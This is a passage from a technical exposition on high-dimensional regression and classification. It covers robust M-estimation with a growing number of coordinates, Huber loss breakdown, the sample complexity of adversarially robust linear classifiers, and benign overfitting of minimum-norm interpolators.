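### The extra Gaussian term

Noureddine El Karoui, Derek Bean, Peter Bickel, Chingway Lim and Bin Yu worked out what happens when d/n tends to a constant below one. *Robustness and High Dimensional Data* (Bickel, 2012) presents their equations, which come from an argument about leaving samples out.

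Remove sample i, refit the model to the rest, and predict the missing response. The prediction error is

wᵢ − xᵢ·(θ̂₋ᵢ − θ0),

where θ̂₋ᵢ is the refitted vector. The input xᵢ had no influence on θ̂₋ᵢ, so with isotropic Gaussian inputs the second part is Gaussian, and its variance is the excess risk, written r² here. The error is thus distributed as z = w + rZ, with Z a standard Gaussian independent of w. The term rZ vanishes in the low-dimensional regime but not in the proportional one.

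Putting the sample back pulls the fit towards it. Its residual shrinks from z to the value R that solves R + cψ(R) = z, where c is, in the limit, the same positive number for every sample. Two equations then determine c and r:

E[dR/dz] = 1 − γ and E[(z − R)²] = γr².

For least squares, they give R = (1 − γ)z and the familiar limit r² = σ²γ/(1 − γ). At d = n/2, the error on a left-out sample has variance 2σ², while the training residuals have variance σ²/2. An analyst who estimates the noise level from the training residuals would therefore underestimate it.

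The original derivation was heuristic. Donoho and Montanari (2013), in *High Dimensional Robust M-Estimation*, proved the result for Gaussian inputs and strongly convex losses, whose curvature stays above a positive constant. They built an iterative algorithm that converges to the M-estimator and tracked its error at each step. Errors in the other coefficients add noise to the estimate of each coefficient, and the level of this noise converges to a positive value. In ten simulated datasets with n = 1000, d = 200 and outliers in 5% of the responses, the average errors were very close to the predictions.

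Their proof also shows that V is at least n/(n − d) times the classical optimum 1/I. At d = n/2, every loss the theorem covers therefore gives at least twice the variance that classical theory predicts for the best loss.

### When least squares beats absolute deviations

Under absolute deviations, R is zero whenever |z| is at most c. By the first equation, this happens for a fraction γ of the samples, so the fit passes exactly through about d of the n noisy training responses. The table gives the excess risk when the noise has variance 1. The figures for absolute deviations were calculated from the two equations, not taken from published results.

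| d/n | Least squares, either noise | Absolute deviations, Gaussian noise | Absolute deviations, double-exponential noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 5.2 |

Under double-exponential noise, least absolute deviations loses most of its advantage over least squares by d/n = 0.2. Solving the equations shows that the two methods tie at d/n ≈ 0.295. With 1,000 samples, least squares is therefore better when there are about 300 or more coefficients, even though least absolute deviations is the maximum-likelihood method for this noise.

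The extra Gaussian term explains the reversal. Absolute deviations benefit from the sharp peak of the noise density at zero, and adding an independent Gaussian rounds off that peak. Where the two losses tie, r² is about 0.42σ², and the density of z at zero is 45% lower than that of the noise alone. As d/n rises further, the Gaussian term dominates z, which favors least squares because it is the better loss for Gaussian noise.

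Bickel showed simulations with 100 and 1,000 samples, each averaged over 1,000 datasets. With 1,000 samples, the average risk of absolute deviations was within about 2.5% of the prediction across the whole range of d/n, for both kinds of noise. The ratio of the two methods' risks under double-exponential noise followed the predicted curve and crossed one.

The threshold of 0.295 is specific to double-exponential noise, which has only moderately heavy tails, and is not a general rule. The risk of least squares is proportional to the noise variance, so if the variance is infinite, least squares cannot have the lower risk at any ratio.

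### The best loss at a given ratio

The classical argument for maximum likelihood can be repeated with z in place of w. The excess risk of any convex loss satisfies

r² ≥ γ / I(w + rZ),

where I(w + rZ) is the Fisher information of the noise after the Gaussian has smoothed it. A loss attains the bound if its effective pull, z − R, is proportional to the maximum-likelihood score for z. The best loss therefore depends on d/n as well as on the noise. Bean, Bickel and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal M-estimation in high-dimensional regression*, give an algorithm that computes it when the noise distribution is known.

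For double-exponential noise with variance 1 and d = n/2, the lower bound on the error is about 0.91, compared with errors of 1.0 for least squares and 1.2 for absolute deviations. Classical theory predicts that knowing the noise distribution halves the error relative to least squares. At this ratio it reduces the error by only about 9%, so a practitioner who uses least squares loses little accuracy.

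### Huber's estimator and its breakdown

In practice nobody knows the noise distribution exactly. Huber modelled this as a game in which a fraction 1 − q of the noise terms are standard Gaussian, an opponent chooses the distribution of the rest, and the statistician chooses the loss that minimises the worst-case V. With d fixed, the solution is Huber's loss with a suitable cap. The worst-case V is then 1/I*(q), which is finite for every q below one. Here I*(q) is the lowest Fisher information the opponent can force.

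Donoho and Montanari (2015), in *Variance Breakdown of Huber (M)-estimators*, solved the game for the proportional regime, with the statistician restricted to Huber losses. The worst-case V becomes

1 / (I*(q) − d/n),

and it is infinite once I*(q) falls to d/n or below. With 5% contamination, the worst case is 1.26 for fixed d and 3.38 at d = n/2. With 18.75% it is about 2 for fixed d, but Donoho and Montanari compute 136 at d = n/2, where breakdown occurs at about 19%.

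They also report an old rule of thumb among crystallographers, to keep at least five samples per coefficient. At that ratio, the formula predicts breakdown at about 46% contamination, so the rule leaves a wide margin.

The breakdown can be understood through a link between Huber's loss and the Lasso, which is least squares with a penalty on the sum of absolute coefficients. *A unifying tutorial on Approximate Message Passing* (2021) describes the link as a case of a general duality. Minimising Huber's loss is equivalent to giving every response its own adjustable correction, penalising the absolute size of the corrections, and fitting the corrected responses by least squares. Fitting the d coefficients uses up d of the n equations, which leaves n − d to determine n corrections. Estimating the corrections can still work if most of the true ones are near zero. As d grows, fewer equations are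 left, and a smaller share of outliers is enough to make the method fail.

In simulations with n = 500 and d = 250, Donoho and Montanari set the contaminated noise terms to plus or minus a fixed size. With 5% contamination, the standard error per coefficient (scaled so that its square is V) rose from 1.59 for outliers of size 2 to 1.84, the theoretical ceiling, for outliers of size 100. With 18.75% contamination, the same change in outlier size raised it from 1.99 to 37.9, far above the ceiling of about 11.7.

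Chance variation in the number of outliers probably explains the excess. At this rate, a sample of 500 contains 94 outliers on average, and breakdown starts at about 96, so roughly four samples in ten are past it. The limiting formula is too optimistic near the breakdown point for samples of this size.

Huber's loss is still far better than least squares against gross outliers. With 5% of the noise terms at ±100 and d = n/2, least squares has a standard error of about 32. The ratio d/n changes which loss is better when the tails are moderate, and limits how much contamination a robust loss can withstand when they are extreme.

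### Extensions and open conditions

Several of the original assumptions were unnecessary. Donoho and Montanari's first theorem required a strongly convex loss, which excluded Huber's, but they extended the result to Huber's loss in 2015. *Asymptotic behavior of unregularized and ridge-regularized high-dimensional robust regression estimators* (2013) gives an independent proof that does not require Gaussian inputs. *Can we trust the bootstrap in high-dimension?* (2016) summarises this line of work, which also allows the inputs to vary in length. Correlations between coordinates do not affect the excess risk, because a change of variables removes them.

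*Asymptotics for high dimensional regression M-estimates* proves that individual coefficients have approximately Gaussian errors for a broad class of fixed input matrices, but also gives a counterexample. When a coefficient depends on only a few samples, such as the level of one small group, its error distribution keeps the shape of the noise distribution because there are too few samples to average the noise out.

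Koriyama points out in the slides *Existence of solutions to the nonlinear equations characterizing the precise error* that earlier results for a loss with an added penalty assumed that the limiting equations have exactly one solution, although nobody had proved this for a general pair of loss and penalty.

*Adaptive Huber Regression* (2017) studies how to choose the cap using finite-sample bounds instead of exact limits. If the noise has finite variance, a well-tuned cap gives error bounds like those usually obtained only for noise with Gaussian-like tails. If only moments of some order below two are finite, the best achievable convergence rate is slower.

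### Comparison with adversarial training

In the proportional regime, estimation error adds a Gaussian term to the prediction error on every new input, which affects both M-estimation and adversarial training. This term changes which loss is best for an M-estimator, and it enlarges the residuals that the attack amplifies in adversarial training. When d/n goes to zero, the term disappears and the classical advice holds in both problems.

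With symmetric noise, the M-estimators above estimate θ0 whatever the loss, so the choice of loss affects only the size of the random error. Adversarial training instead estimates a shrunken vector.

The error of an unpenalised M-estimate does not depend on the signal θ0, because adding a fixed linear function of the inputs to the responses shifts the estimate by exactly that function's coefficients. The threshold of 0.295 is therefore the same for strong and weak signals. The results for adversarial training, by contrast, all depend on ‖θ0‖/σ, because shrinkage adds more bias when the signal is strong.

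The reversals happen at different ratios. Least squares starts to outperform least absolute deviations while n is still more than three times d. Once d exceeds n, the choice between them no longer matters, because any exact fit minimises both losses and the minimum-norm interpolator is the same for each. Adversarial training still depends on the attack radius when d exceeds n, provided that radius is above the interpolation radius.

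## Classification: how much data robust accuracy needs

Classification loss counts mistakes, while regression loss depends on the size of each error. This difference affects both how a model can be made robust and how much data that takes. The label y is now +1 or −1, and a linear classifier predicts the sign of θ·x. Its standard error is the share of fresh test points it gets wrong, and its robust error is the share it gets wrong after the worst perturbation of size at most ε to each point. These are the standard and adversarial risks for a loss that counts mistakes.

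### What changes when the loss counts mistakes

Multiplying θ by a positive number leaves every predicted sign unchanged, so only the direction of θ matters. Shrinking the coefficients therefore has no effect in classification, whereas in the regression example the best defence was to shrink them by almost half.

An attack can move θ·x by at most ε‖θ‖, so the attacker succeeds when yθ·x is below ε‖θ‖. For a Euclidean attack, this means the point lies on the wrong side of the decision boundary or within ε of it. The counterpart of the null predictor is a classifier that always gives the same answer. No attack can change that answer, so its robust error is 1/2 when the classes are equally common.

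A classifier can also fit perturbed training data exactly, by keeping every training point more than ε away from the boundary on the correct side. When d is much larger than n, this is possible even with random labels. For isotropic Gaussian inputs, some direction then separates the two classes of training points with a margin of about √(d/n). With n = 1000 and d = 100,000, a classifier can therefore label every training point correctly under any attack of size up to about 10 without having learned anything. In the proportional regime, the largest attack under which adversarial training still interpolates shrinks to zero for regression but stays positive for classification with random labels, at about 0.47 when n = d.

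### The Gaussian model

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, compared the number of samples needed for standard and for robust accuracy. In their main model, an input is x = yμ + noise, where the noise coordinates are independent Gaussians with variance σ². The class mean μ has length √d, so its typical coordinate is about 1, and σ is at most a small constant times d^(1/4). The attacks are ℓ∞ attacks of size ε. A linear classifier then has robust error

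Φ(−(θ·μ − ε‖θ‖₁) / (σ‖θ‖)),

and setting ε = 0 gives its standard error.

In this model, the classifier θ = yx, built from a single training point, has a standard error of at most 1% with high probability in any dimension. For robust accuracy, Schmidt and colleagues average yᵢxᵢ over n training points. The resulting classifier has a robust error of at most 1% once n reaches a constant times ε²√d, for ε between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4. They also prove that if n is below a constant times ε²√d/log d, no learning algorithm achieves noticeably better robust accuracy than always giving the same answer.

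The √d comes from estimation errors in the average. Each coordinate differs from μ by about σ/√n. On an unaltered test point, the effects of these errors are as often positive as negative, so they mostly cancel. Under attack they add up, because the attacker pushes every coordinate of the test point against the sign of its coefficient. The signal contributes about d to yθ·x, and when estimation errors dominate the coefficients, the attack removes about 0.8εdσ/√n. Averaging therefore needs n of order ε²σ², which is ε²√d when σ is of order d^(1/4).

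For the lower bound, Schmidt and colleagues let μ be random, with independent standard Gaussian coordinates. The best guess of μ is then its average value given the training data. The attacker subtracts this guess from every positive input and adds it to every negative one, so the two classes look the same to anyone who knows only the training data. The attack is possible as long as no coordinate of the guess exceeds ε, and the same attack works against every algorithm.

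The next table shows how the gap grows. It gives the approximate number of samples needed for an error of 1%, using random means of this kind, σ² = 0.4√d and ε = 0.5. The figures are calculations from the model, not published results.

| d | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, best possible rule | Robust accuracy, averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 10 | 17 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 37 | 99 |
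| 100,000,000 | 1 | 200 | 830 |

The best possible rule starts from the same best guess of μ, sets coordinates smaller than ε to zero and moves the others towards zero by ε. This stops the attacker from exploiting thousands of small, unreliable coefficients. With a million coordinates and 40 samples, its robust error is about 0.5%, while that of averaging is nearly 100%, far worse than a constant answer. The general lower bound is much weaker, since in the same example it guarantees a robust error near one half only up to three samples.

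Here n grows like √d, so d/n goes to infinity, but learning still succeeds. Regression failed in that regime because the running example keeps the signal-to-noise ratio fixed, whereas in the model of Schmidt and colleagues the distance between the class means grows like d^(1/4) relative to the noise. If that relative distance stayed fixed, even standard accuracy would need n of order d, as Kolmogorov's formula for the same kind of classifier implies.

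The gap also depends on the data and on the type of classifier. In a second model, every coordinate is +1 or −1 and agrees with its class slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need roughly √d samples for robust accuracy. A classifier that first rounds every coordinate to the nearer of +1 and −1 needs only one sample, because rounding undoes any attack with ε below 1. Schmidt and colleagues found that adding a rounding step to neural networks also greatly reduced the number of samples needed for robust accuracy on MNIST, whose pixels are nearly black or white. It made no significant difference on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10.

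### The same rate with a larger constant

Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, dropped most of the assumptions about signal strength, covariance and type of attack. They start from an earlier description of the best robust classifier. For isotropic noise with σ = 1, its coefficients are μ moved as close to zero as the attack allows. An ℓ∞ attack moves every coordinate towards zero by ε, as in the table above. A Euclidean attack shortens μ by ε without changing its direction. Under Euclidean attacks and isotropic noise, the same direction is therefore best for both standard and robust accuracy, as long as ε is below ‖μ‖. In regression, by contrast, any attack on noisy responses moved the target.

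Let s be the length of the remaining vector. The lowest possible robust error is Φ(−s). Dan and colleagues prove that the best achievable excess over it, in the worst case over models with the same s, is roughly

e^(−s²/2) × d/n.

The same expression holds for standard error with s = ‖μ‖. At a fixed signal strength, standard and robust accuracy therefore both approach their optimum as d/n goes to zero, and requiring robustness changes only the constant. For Euclidean attacks, the constant grows by a factor of about exp(ε‖μ‖ − ε²/2). With ‖μ‖ = 3 and ε = 1, the factor is about 12, and the lowest possible error rises from 0.13% to 2.3%. If ‖μ‖ grows like √d and ε is a fixed fraction of ‖μ‖, the factor is exponential in d.

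Two problems that are equally easy without an attack can have very different values of s. Dan and colleagues give an example with ‖μ‖ = 6 and an ℓ∞ attack of size 6/√d. If μ is spread evenly over all coordinates, the attack cancels it, and no classifier does better than always giving the same answer. If μ has a single nonzero coordinate, the attack barely shortens it, and for large d the lowest robust error is around one in a hundred million or less.

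### Classes separated by a gap

In the Gaussian model, the lowest possible error is higher for the robust task than for the standard task. *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2020) considers the case where some linear classifier makes no mistakes even under attack. The robust task still needs more data in this case if the attack uses up all the space between the classes. For every algorithm and every n, there is a distribution on which the expected robust error is at least a constant times d/n. On the same distributions, the classifier with the largest margin has an error without an attack of order 1/n in any dimension, as long as the diameter of the data is at most a fixed multiple of the margin.

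The difference is visible in two dimensions, where many lines separate the two classes but only one stays at distance ε from both. Finding that line requires samples near the edge of each class that faces the other, and the number needed grows with the dimension d.

If the classes stay apart even after the attack, the bound no longer depends on d. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use a variant of the perceptron, a simple algorithm that goes through the samples one by one. For each sample, the variant computes the worst perturbation of the input. If the current coefficients misclassify the perturbed input, it adds that input times its label to the coefficients. Its expected robust error is at most of order (D/M)²/n, where D is the diameter of the perturbed data and M is the margin that remains after the attack. If D is 20 times M, the bound is of order 400/n in any dimension.

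The bound can still depend on the dimension through the diameter D. For isotropic inputs, D grows like √d, so at a fixed remaining margin the bound is again of order d/n. The bound is independent of dimension only for data whose diameter does not grow with d.

### When adversarial training hurts

These bounds concern the best algorithm for the task, but adversarial training can do worse than standard training when there are few samples, as Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang report in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022). One of their experiments used Waterbirds, a dataset of bird images, with an attack of size 0.3 that changes the illumination. Adversarial training gave a higher robust error than standard training with fewer than about 200 training images, and a lower one with more.

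In the small-sample range, robust error also rose with the training radius. To find out why, they trained on 20 images and split robust error into standard error and susceptibility to the attack. As the training radius increased, susceptibility fell slightly, but standard error rose much more. They also found cases on CIFAR-10, with other attacks, where adversarial training increased robust error.

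A linear example, calculated here, shows how this can happen. Suppose one coordinate equals 4y and another 1,000 contain independent standard Gaussian noise. The attack shifts the informative coordinate by up to 2, which never changes its sign and so preserves the label. Training picks the classifier with the largest margin.

With 20 samples, the noise coordinates alone can separate the training points with a margin of about 7. Standard training weights the informative coordinate and the best noise direction in the ratio 4 to 7. In adversarial training at radius 2, the attack reduces the informative coordinate to 2, so the ratio becomes 2 to 7. The classifier then relies more on accidental patterns in the noise, which the attack does not change. Compared with standard training, adversarial training raises the standard error from 1% to 13% and the robust error from 13% to 28%.

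With 200 samples, the noise margin falls to about 2, and the robust errors are 0.003% and 2.3%. Beyond about 2,000 samples, noise can no longer separate the classes, and both methods use only the informative coordinate. More data therefore removes the harm from adversarial training in this example, but never makes it better than standard training. The later benefit on Waterbirds requires something this example lacks, such as a feature that is accurate on ordinary images but easy to attack.

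The harm in the example also depends on the attack targeting the informative coordinate. A Euclidean attack lowers every linear classifier's margin by ε, so the same classifier still has the largest margin.

### When more data hurts

Min, Chen and Karbasi prove in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) that the effect of more training data on an adversarially robust model depends on the strength of the attack. Under a weak attack, more data always improves performance on test data. Under a medium attack, the test loss can fall, rise and then fall again as the training set grows. Under a strong attack, the test loss rises with more data, except for a possible brief drop at the start.

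The best robust rule described earlier drops any coordinate that the attacker could reverse, which gives one mechanism for the strong-attack case. Suppose a coordinate has class mean 1 and noise with standard deviation 2, and ε = 1.5. The attacker can reverse this coordinate, so a robust model should ignore it. Suppose also that training keeps a coordinate only when its estimated mean exceeds ε in absolute value. With four samples, training keeps this coordinate with the correct sign 31% of the time and with the wrong sign less than 1% of the time. With 64 samples, it keeps the coordinate only 2% of the time. Standard accuracy falls as the sample grows because the model more often ignores a coordinate that would have helped on unaltered inputs.

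The same effect appeared in the regression example, where more data brought a model trained at radius 1 closer to the null predictor and raised its standard risk.

### Exact errors in the proportional regime

*A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) derives exact limits for classifiers when n and d grow together. In its model, the inputs are Gaussian and the label is the sign of θ0·x, possibly with noise. The classifier minimises a convex loss on attacked training data plus a ridge penalty. As in regression, a small system of equations determines the length of the estimate and its alignment with θ0.

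For isotropic inputs and noise-free labels, the standard error is the angle between θ̂ and θ0 divided by 180 degrees. The robust error is the standard error plus the boundary error, which is the share of test points that the model classifies correctly but that an attacker can move across the decision boundary.

When all directions in the input have the same variance and the attack treats them equally, θ0 is the best direction with or without an attack. Tanner and colleagues note that in this case, with plenty of data, every kind of adversarial training performs the same. They therefore divide the coordinates into blocks that differ in variance, importance for the label and exposure to attack. They find that training can defend some directions without reducing accuracy, but defending others involves a trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

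The Gaussian class model illustrates why such differences matter. Suppose two coordinates both have class mean 1, with noise of standard deviation 1 in the first and 0.2 in the second. The most accurate classifier gives the second coordinate 25 times the weight of the first. A Euclidean attack of size 0.9 can almost cancel the second coordinate, so the classifier's robust error is 25%. Reducing the weight ratio to about 4 lowers the robust error to 16%, while the standard error stays below 0.01%.

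### Separating label-preserving attacks from other errors

A model can have a high robust error even if it has learned the true boundary. With isotropic inputs and ε = 0.5, 38% of inputs are close enough to that boundary for a perturbation to push them across it. Robust error counts these inputs as errors even though crossing the boundary changes their true label, so even θ0 has a robust error of 38%.

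Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, use three measures to separate these cases:

- The robust error counts every mistake that some perturbation of size at most ε can cause, along with the mistakes the model makes without an attack.
- The label-preserving robust error allows only perturbations that leave θ0·x unchanged. It still includes the points that the model misclassified before the attack.
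- The label-preserving boundary error counts only the points that the model classified correctly before such an attack.

As in regression, a label-preserving Euclidean attack can exploit only the part of θ̂ orthogonal to θ0. With noise-free labels, such an attack of size ε is exactly as damaging as an unrestricted attack of size ε times the sine of the angle between θ̂ and θ0. The table gives errors calculated from the formulas for isotropic inputs and ε = 0.5.

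| Cosine of the angle to θ0 | Standard error | Robust error | Label-preserving robust error | Label-preserving boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 55% | 52% | 18% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 44% | 34% | 14% |
| 0.95 | 10% | 39% | 17% | 7% |
| 1 | 0% | 38% | 0% | 0% |

As the estimate improves, the robust error levels off at 38% while both label-preserving errors go to zero. Better training can remove only part of the estimation error that causes the label-preserving errors. Vilucchio and colleagues point out that even the best possible estimator stays misaligned with θ0 at any finite n/d, unless θ0 has special structure such as sparsity. Its standard error shrinks only in proportion to d/n.

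Keeping θ0·x fixed is stricter than keeping the label fixed, because an input far from the true boundary can move towards it without crossing. The label-preserving measures are therefore lower bounds on the damage from attacks that leave the label unchanged, and the ordinary robust error is an upper bound. The difference can be large. In the example with one informative coordinate, the attack always changes θ0·x without changing the label, so these measures would not count it.

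### What overparameterisation does to each measure

Vilucchio and colleagues also study a model in which the label depends on hidden coordinates. The classifier sees d features, which are noisy versions of the hidden coordinates, and the attacker perturbs the hidden coordinates themselves. They hold the ratio of n to the number of hidden coordinates fixed, increase d/n, and tune the ridge penalty and training radius for each case.

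Over the moderate range of d/n plotted, the robust error and the label-preserving boundary error stay nearly flat or rise slightly as d/n grows, while the label-preserving robust error falls. All three fall with more data, but the curves for different numbers of features cross, so no single level of overparameterisation is best at every sample size. A trained two-layer neural network showed the same trends on data from this model.

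The trends for the two label-preserving measures reverse in the limit where d/n goes to infinity. Vilucchio and colleagues prove that, for logistic loss, Euclidean attacks and noise-free labels, the label-preserving robust error eventually rises and the boundary error eventually falls.

The design of the features helps explain the reversal. In the main version of the model, each new feature reveals another hidden coordinate until all are visible, and every later feature is pure noise. As noise features accumulate, the classifier's alignment with the true rule shrinks to zero and its standard error approaches one half. The attacker then has fewer correct predictions to overturn, so the boundary error can fall while the total error rises.

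The isotropic example shows the same effect on a small scale. When the cosine drops from 0.2 to 0, the boundary error falls from 19.5% to 19.1%, but the label-preserving robust error rises from 63% to 69%. A low boundary error therefore suggests that a classifier is robust only if the standard error is also low.

### Errors that more data cannot remove

Some robust error persists even with unlimited data because the method converges to the wrong classifier. The averaging classifier of Schmidt and colleagues converges to μ, which is the best direction for standard accuracy but generally not for accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks. Dan and colleagues showed this in a simulation with 50 coordinates and ε = 0.1. In one case, the first coordinate of μ was 1.1 and the others were 0.1, so the attack could cancel all but the first. As the sample size grew to 12,800, the excess robust error of averaging levelled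 off above zero, while that of their own estimator kept falling. With unlimited data, the formula for the Gaussian model gives a robust error of 19.9% for averaging, compared with the optimum of 15.9%.

The training loss can also cause a persistent error. The number of mistakes is hard to minimise directly, so adversarial training minimises a surrogate, usually a convex function such as the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−yf(x))), where f(x) is the score whose sign gives the prediction.

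With unlimited data from the Gaussian class model, this substitution does no harm for linear classifiers. After the worst attack, yθ·x is still Gaussian. Among coefficient vectors θ that give it the same spread, the one that gives the highest mean has the lowest expected loss, for any decreasing loss function, and also the lowest robust error. Adversarial training therefore finds the best direction as long as some classifier does better than always giving the same answer, so any excess robust error in this model comes from limited data or incomplete optimisation.

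For other data, a convex surrogate can fail completely. Suppose inputs are −1 or +1 with equal probability, the label equals the input, and the attack has size 2. The attacker can move both inputs to 0, where any prediction is wrong for one of them, so the lowest possible robust error is 1/2, which a constant answer achieves. The score f(x) = 0.01x has a robust error of 1, because the attacker can move either input across 0. Yet its logistic loss under attack is 0.698, close to the lowest possible value of 0.693. Making the slope smaller brings the loss as close to the minimum as desired without making the classifier any more robust.

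Since this calculation uses the exact distribution, more samples cannot help. The same failure occurs for every decreasing convex loss. When the attacker can make the two classes look alike, a score of zero minimises such a loss, and scores close to zero give almost the same loss whatever their signs. The attack causes the problem here, since f(x) = 0.01x classifies every input correctly without one.

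A capped loss avoids the failure in this example. This loss is 1 whenever yf(x) is zero or negative, and falls to zero as yf(x) increases. The score 0.01x has a loss of 1 under attack, while a large constant score has a loss of 1/2, so minimising the loss gives the best robust error. However, a capped loss is not convex, so gradient descent can get stuck far from its minimum.

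## Effective dimension: interpolation that predicts well but is not robust

The ratio d/n counts every coordinate equally, but real inputs often vary strongly in a few directions and weakly in many others. An interpolator can then predict almost as well as the true coefficients, even when d is a hundred times n.

This example has 1,000 samples with 100,010 independent Gaussian coordinates. Ten strong coordinates have variance 1, and the other 100,000 have variance 0.0001. As before, ‖θ0‖ = σ = 1, and θ0 is nonzero only on the strong coordinates. The minimum-norm interpolator fits all 1,000 noisy responses exactly, yet its excess risk is only about 0.02. If every coordinate had variance 1, its excess risk would be 1.0, the same as the null predictor's. Both cases have the same n and d, so d cannot explain the difference. The figures for this example, here and below, are calculations from the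 model, not published results.

### How weak directions absorb noise

The weak coordinates of an input have total variance s = 100,000 × 0.0001 = 10. The weak part of each training input has a squared length of about s, and the weak parts of different inputs are nearly orthogonal, so XXᵀ is close to the matrix of inner products of the strong parts plus s times the identity. Ridge regression also adds a multiple of the identity, so the interpolator's strong coefficients are almost the same as those of ridge regression on the strong coordinates alone, with penalty λ = s/n. Here the penalty is 0.01, which barely shrinks the coefficients.

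Ridge regression leaves residuals that are mostly noise, and the weak coefficients fit them. As in the isotropic case, adding a small multiple of a training input to the coefficients is enough to correct the fit at that input. Here, the correction for a residual r is r/s times the input's weak part. The weak parts of two inputs have an inner product of typical size s/√N, where N is the number of weak coordinates, so each correction adds about r²/N to the excess risk, and all n corrections add about σ²n/N.

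With k strong coordinates, noise raises the excess risk by about

σ²(k/n + n/N).

Estimating the ten strong coefficients adds 0.01 to the prediction error, and fitting the noise with the weak coordinates adds another 0.01. The strong coordinates are in the low-dimensional regime because k is far below n, and the weak ones are in the very-high-dimensional regime because N is far above n.

### Effective ranks

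Most spectra do not split so neatly into strong and weak. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, found a rule for the general case. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the eigenvalues of the input covariance matrix, which are the variances of the inputs along its principal directions. (The subscript distinguishes them from the ridge penalty λ.) Two effective ranks describe the directions that remain after the first k:

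r_k = (Σ_{i>k} λᵢ) / λ_{k+1} and R_k = (Σ_{i>k} λᵢ)² / Σ_{i>k} λᵢ².

Both equal the number of remaining directions when those directions have equal variances, and both are smaller when a few directions have much larger variances than the rest. *Benign overfitting without concentration* (2021) points out that r_k is a truncated version of the usual effective rank in statistics, which is the sum of all the eigenvalues divided by the largest.

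The boundary between strong and weak directions is k*, the smallest k for which r_k is at least bn, where b is a constant above one. For inputs with light tails, Bartlett and colleagues prove that the expected excess risk is at least a constant times

σ²(k*/n + n/R_{k*}).

Their upper bound has the same form, apart from constants and a term for the error in recovering the signal. With the largest eigenvalue fixed at 1, this term goes to zero if r₀/n does. They therefore call a sequence of covariance matrices benign if r₀/n, k*/n and n/R_{k*} all go to zero. The interpolator is then consistent even though it fits the noise exactly, which is called benign overfitting.

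In the example, r₀ is 20 and r₉ is 11, but r₁₀ and R₁₀ are both 100,000, so k* is 10 for any b up to 100. The three ratios are 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01. Isotropic inputs with d far above n fail the condition on r₀/n because that ratio equals d/n for them.

A spectrum can also fail because its variances decrease too quickly. Suppose λᵢ = 1/i². The variances have a finite sum, so r₀/n goes to zero. But r_k is only about k + 1, so k* is about bn and k*/n does not go to zero. For any k, the largest variances after the first k dominate the rest, so the noise is not spread over enough directions. For Gaussian inputs, the noise then adds about σ² to the excess risk at every large n, as much as in ordinary least squares with two samples per coordinate.

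More generally, when the variances fall like 1/i^α with α above 1, noise adds about σ²(α − 1) to the prediction error. This added error disappears as α approaches 1, but at α = 1 the variances no longer have a finite sum. Bartlett and colleagues show that, in infinite dimensions, eigenvalues of the form i^(−α)/(ln(i + 1))^β are benign only when α = 1 and β > 1. Even then, convergence can be very slow. With β = 2, their bounds imply that the added error falls like 1/log n, so going from a thousand samples to a million only about halves it.

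Many more spectra are benign when the dimension is finite but grows faster than n. Bartlett and colleagues consider eigenvalues that decay exponentially, plus a small equal variance in each of p directions. This spectrum is benign exactly when p grows faster than n and the total added variance grows more slowly than n but is not exponentially small in n. If it were that small, the number of original eigenvalues exceeding it would be proportional to n, and k*/n would not go to zero.

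### Interpolation in fixed dimension

A linear model with fewer coordinates than samples usually cannot interpolate, but a kernel method can. A kernel K(x, x′) measures the similarity of two inputs, and the method predicts with a weighted sum of the similarities K(xᵢ, x) to the training inputs, choosing the weights to reproduce every training response. The resulting predictor is also a minimum-norm interpolator, in a linear model whose features are computed from the d input coordinates and are usually infinite in number, even when d is 1.

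Unlimited features do not make the overfitting benign. Rakhlin and Zhai (2018), in *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon*, study the kernel exp(−c‖x − x′‖), where a larger c makes the similarity fall faster with distance. They prove that in any fixed odd dimension, the interpolator's error stays above a positive constant with probability tending to one as the sample size n grows. The same bound holds simultaneously for every c, so the error stays above it even when c is chosen from the data.

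The proof handles broad and narrow kernels separately. Neighbouring training inputs are about n^(−1/d) apart. If the kernel is at least about that wide, the fitted function is smooth on this scale. It differs from the true function by the full noise at each training input, so it is also wrong over a surrounding region with a volume of order 1/n. The errors over these n regions add up to a constant. If the kernel is much narrower, the fitted function falls back towards zero between the training inputs and misses the signal instead.

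Beaglehole, Belkin and Pandit (2022), in *On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions*, extend the result to a wider class of kernels, including Gaussian and Cauchy kernels, for inputs on an evenly spaced grid. They derive exact formulas for the error and again find that narrowing the kernel reduces the error from noise but worsens the approximation of the true function.

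*Mind the spikes* (Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2023) generalises another inconsistency proof, by Buchholz (2022), to functions that overfit without interpolating. The theorem covers kernels whose norm measures the size of a function's derivatives. If a function's training error is below the noise level by a fixed fraction, and its norm is at most a fixed multiple of the interpolator's, then its excess risk stays above a constant times σ². Stopping gradient descent late, or using a very small ridge penalty, therefore does not restore consistency.

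They argue, however, that smoothness causes the failure, not low dimension. Their remedy is a "spiky-smooth" kernel, which combines a smooth kernel with a very narrow one and changes as n grows. The smooth component learns the signal, while narrow spikes at the training inputs absorb the noise. With a suitable sequence of such kernels, the interpolator is consistent and converges at the best possible rate. Like the weak coordinates in the linear example, the spikes act as a ridge penalty on the smooth component, because they barely overlap and their matrix of similarities is therefore close to a multiple of the identity.

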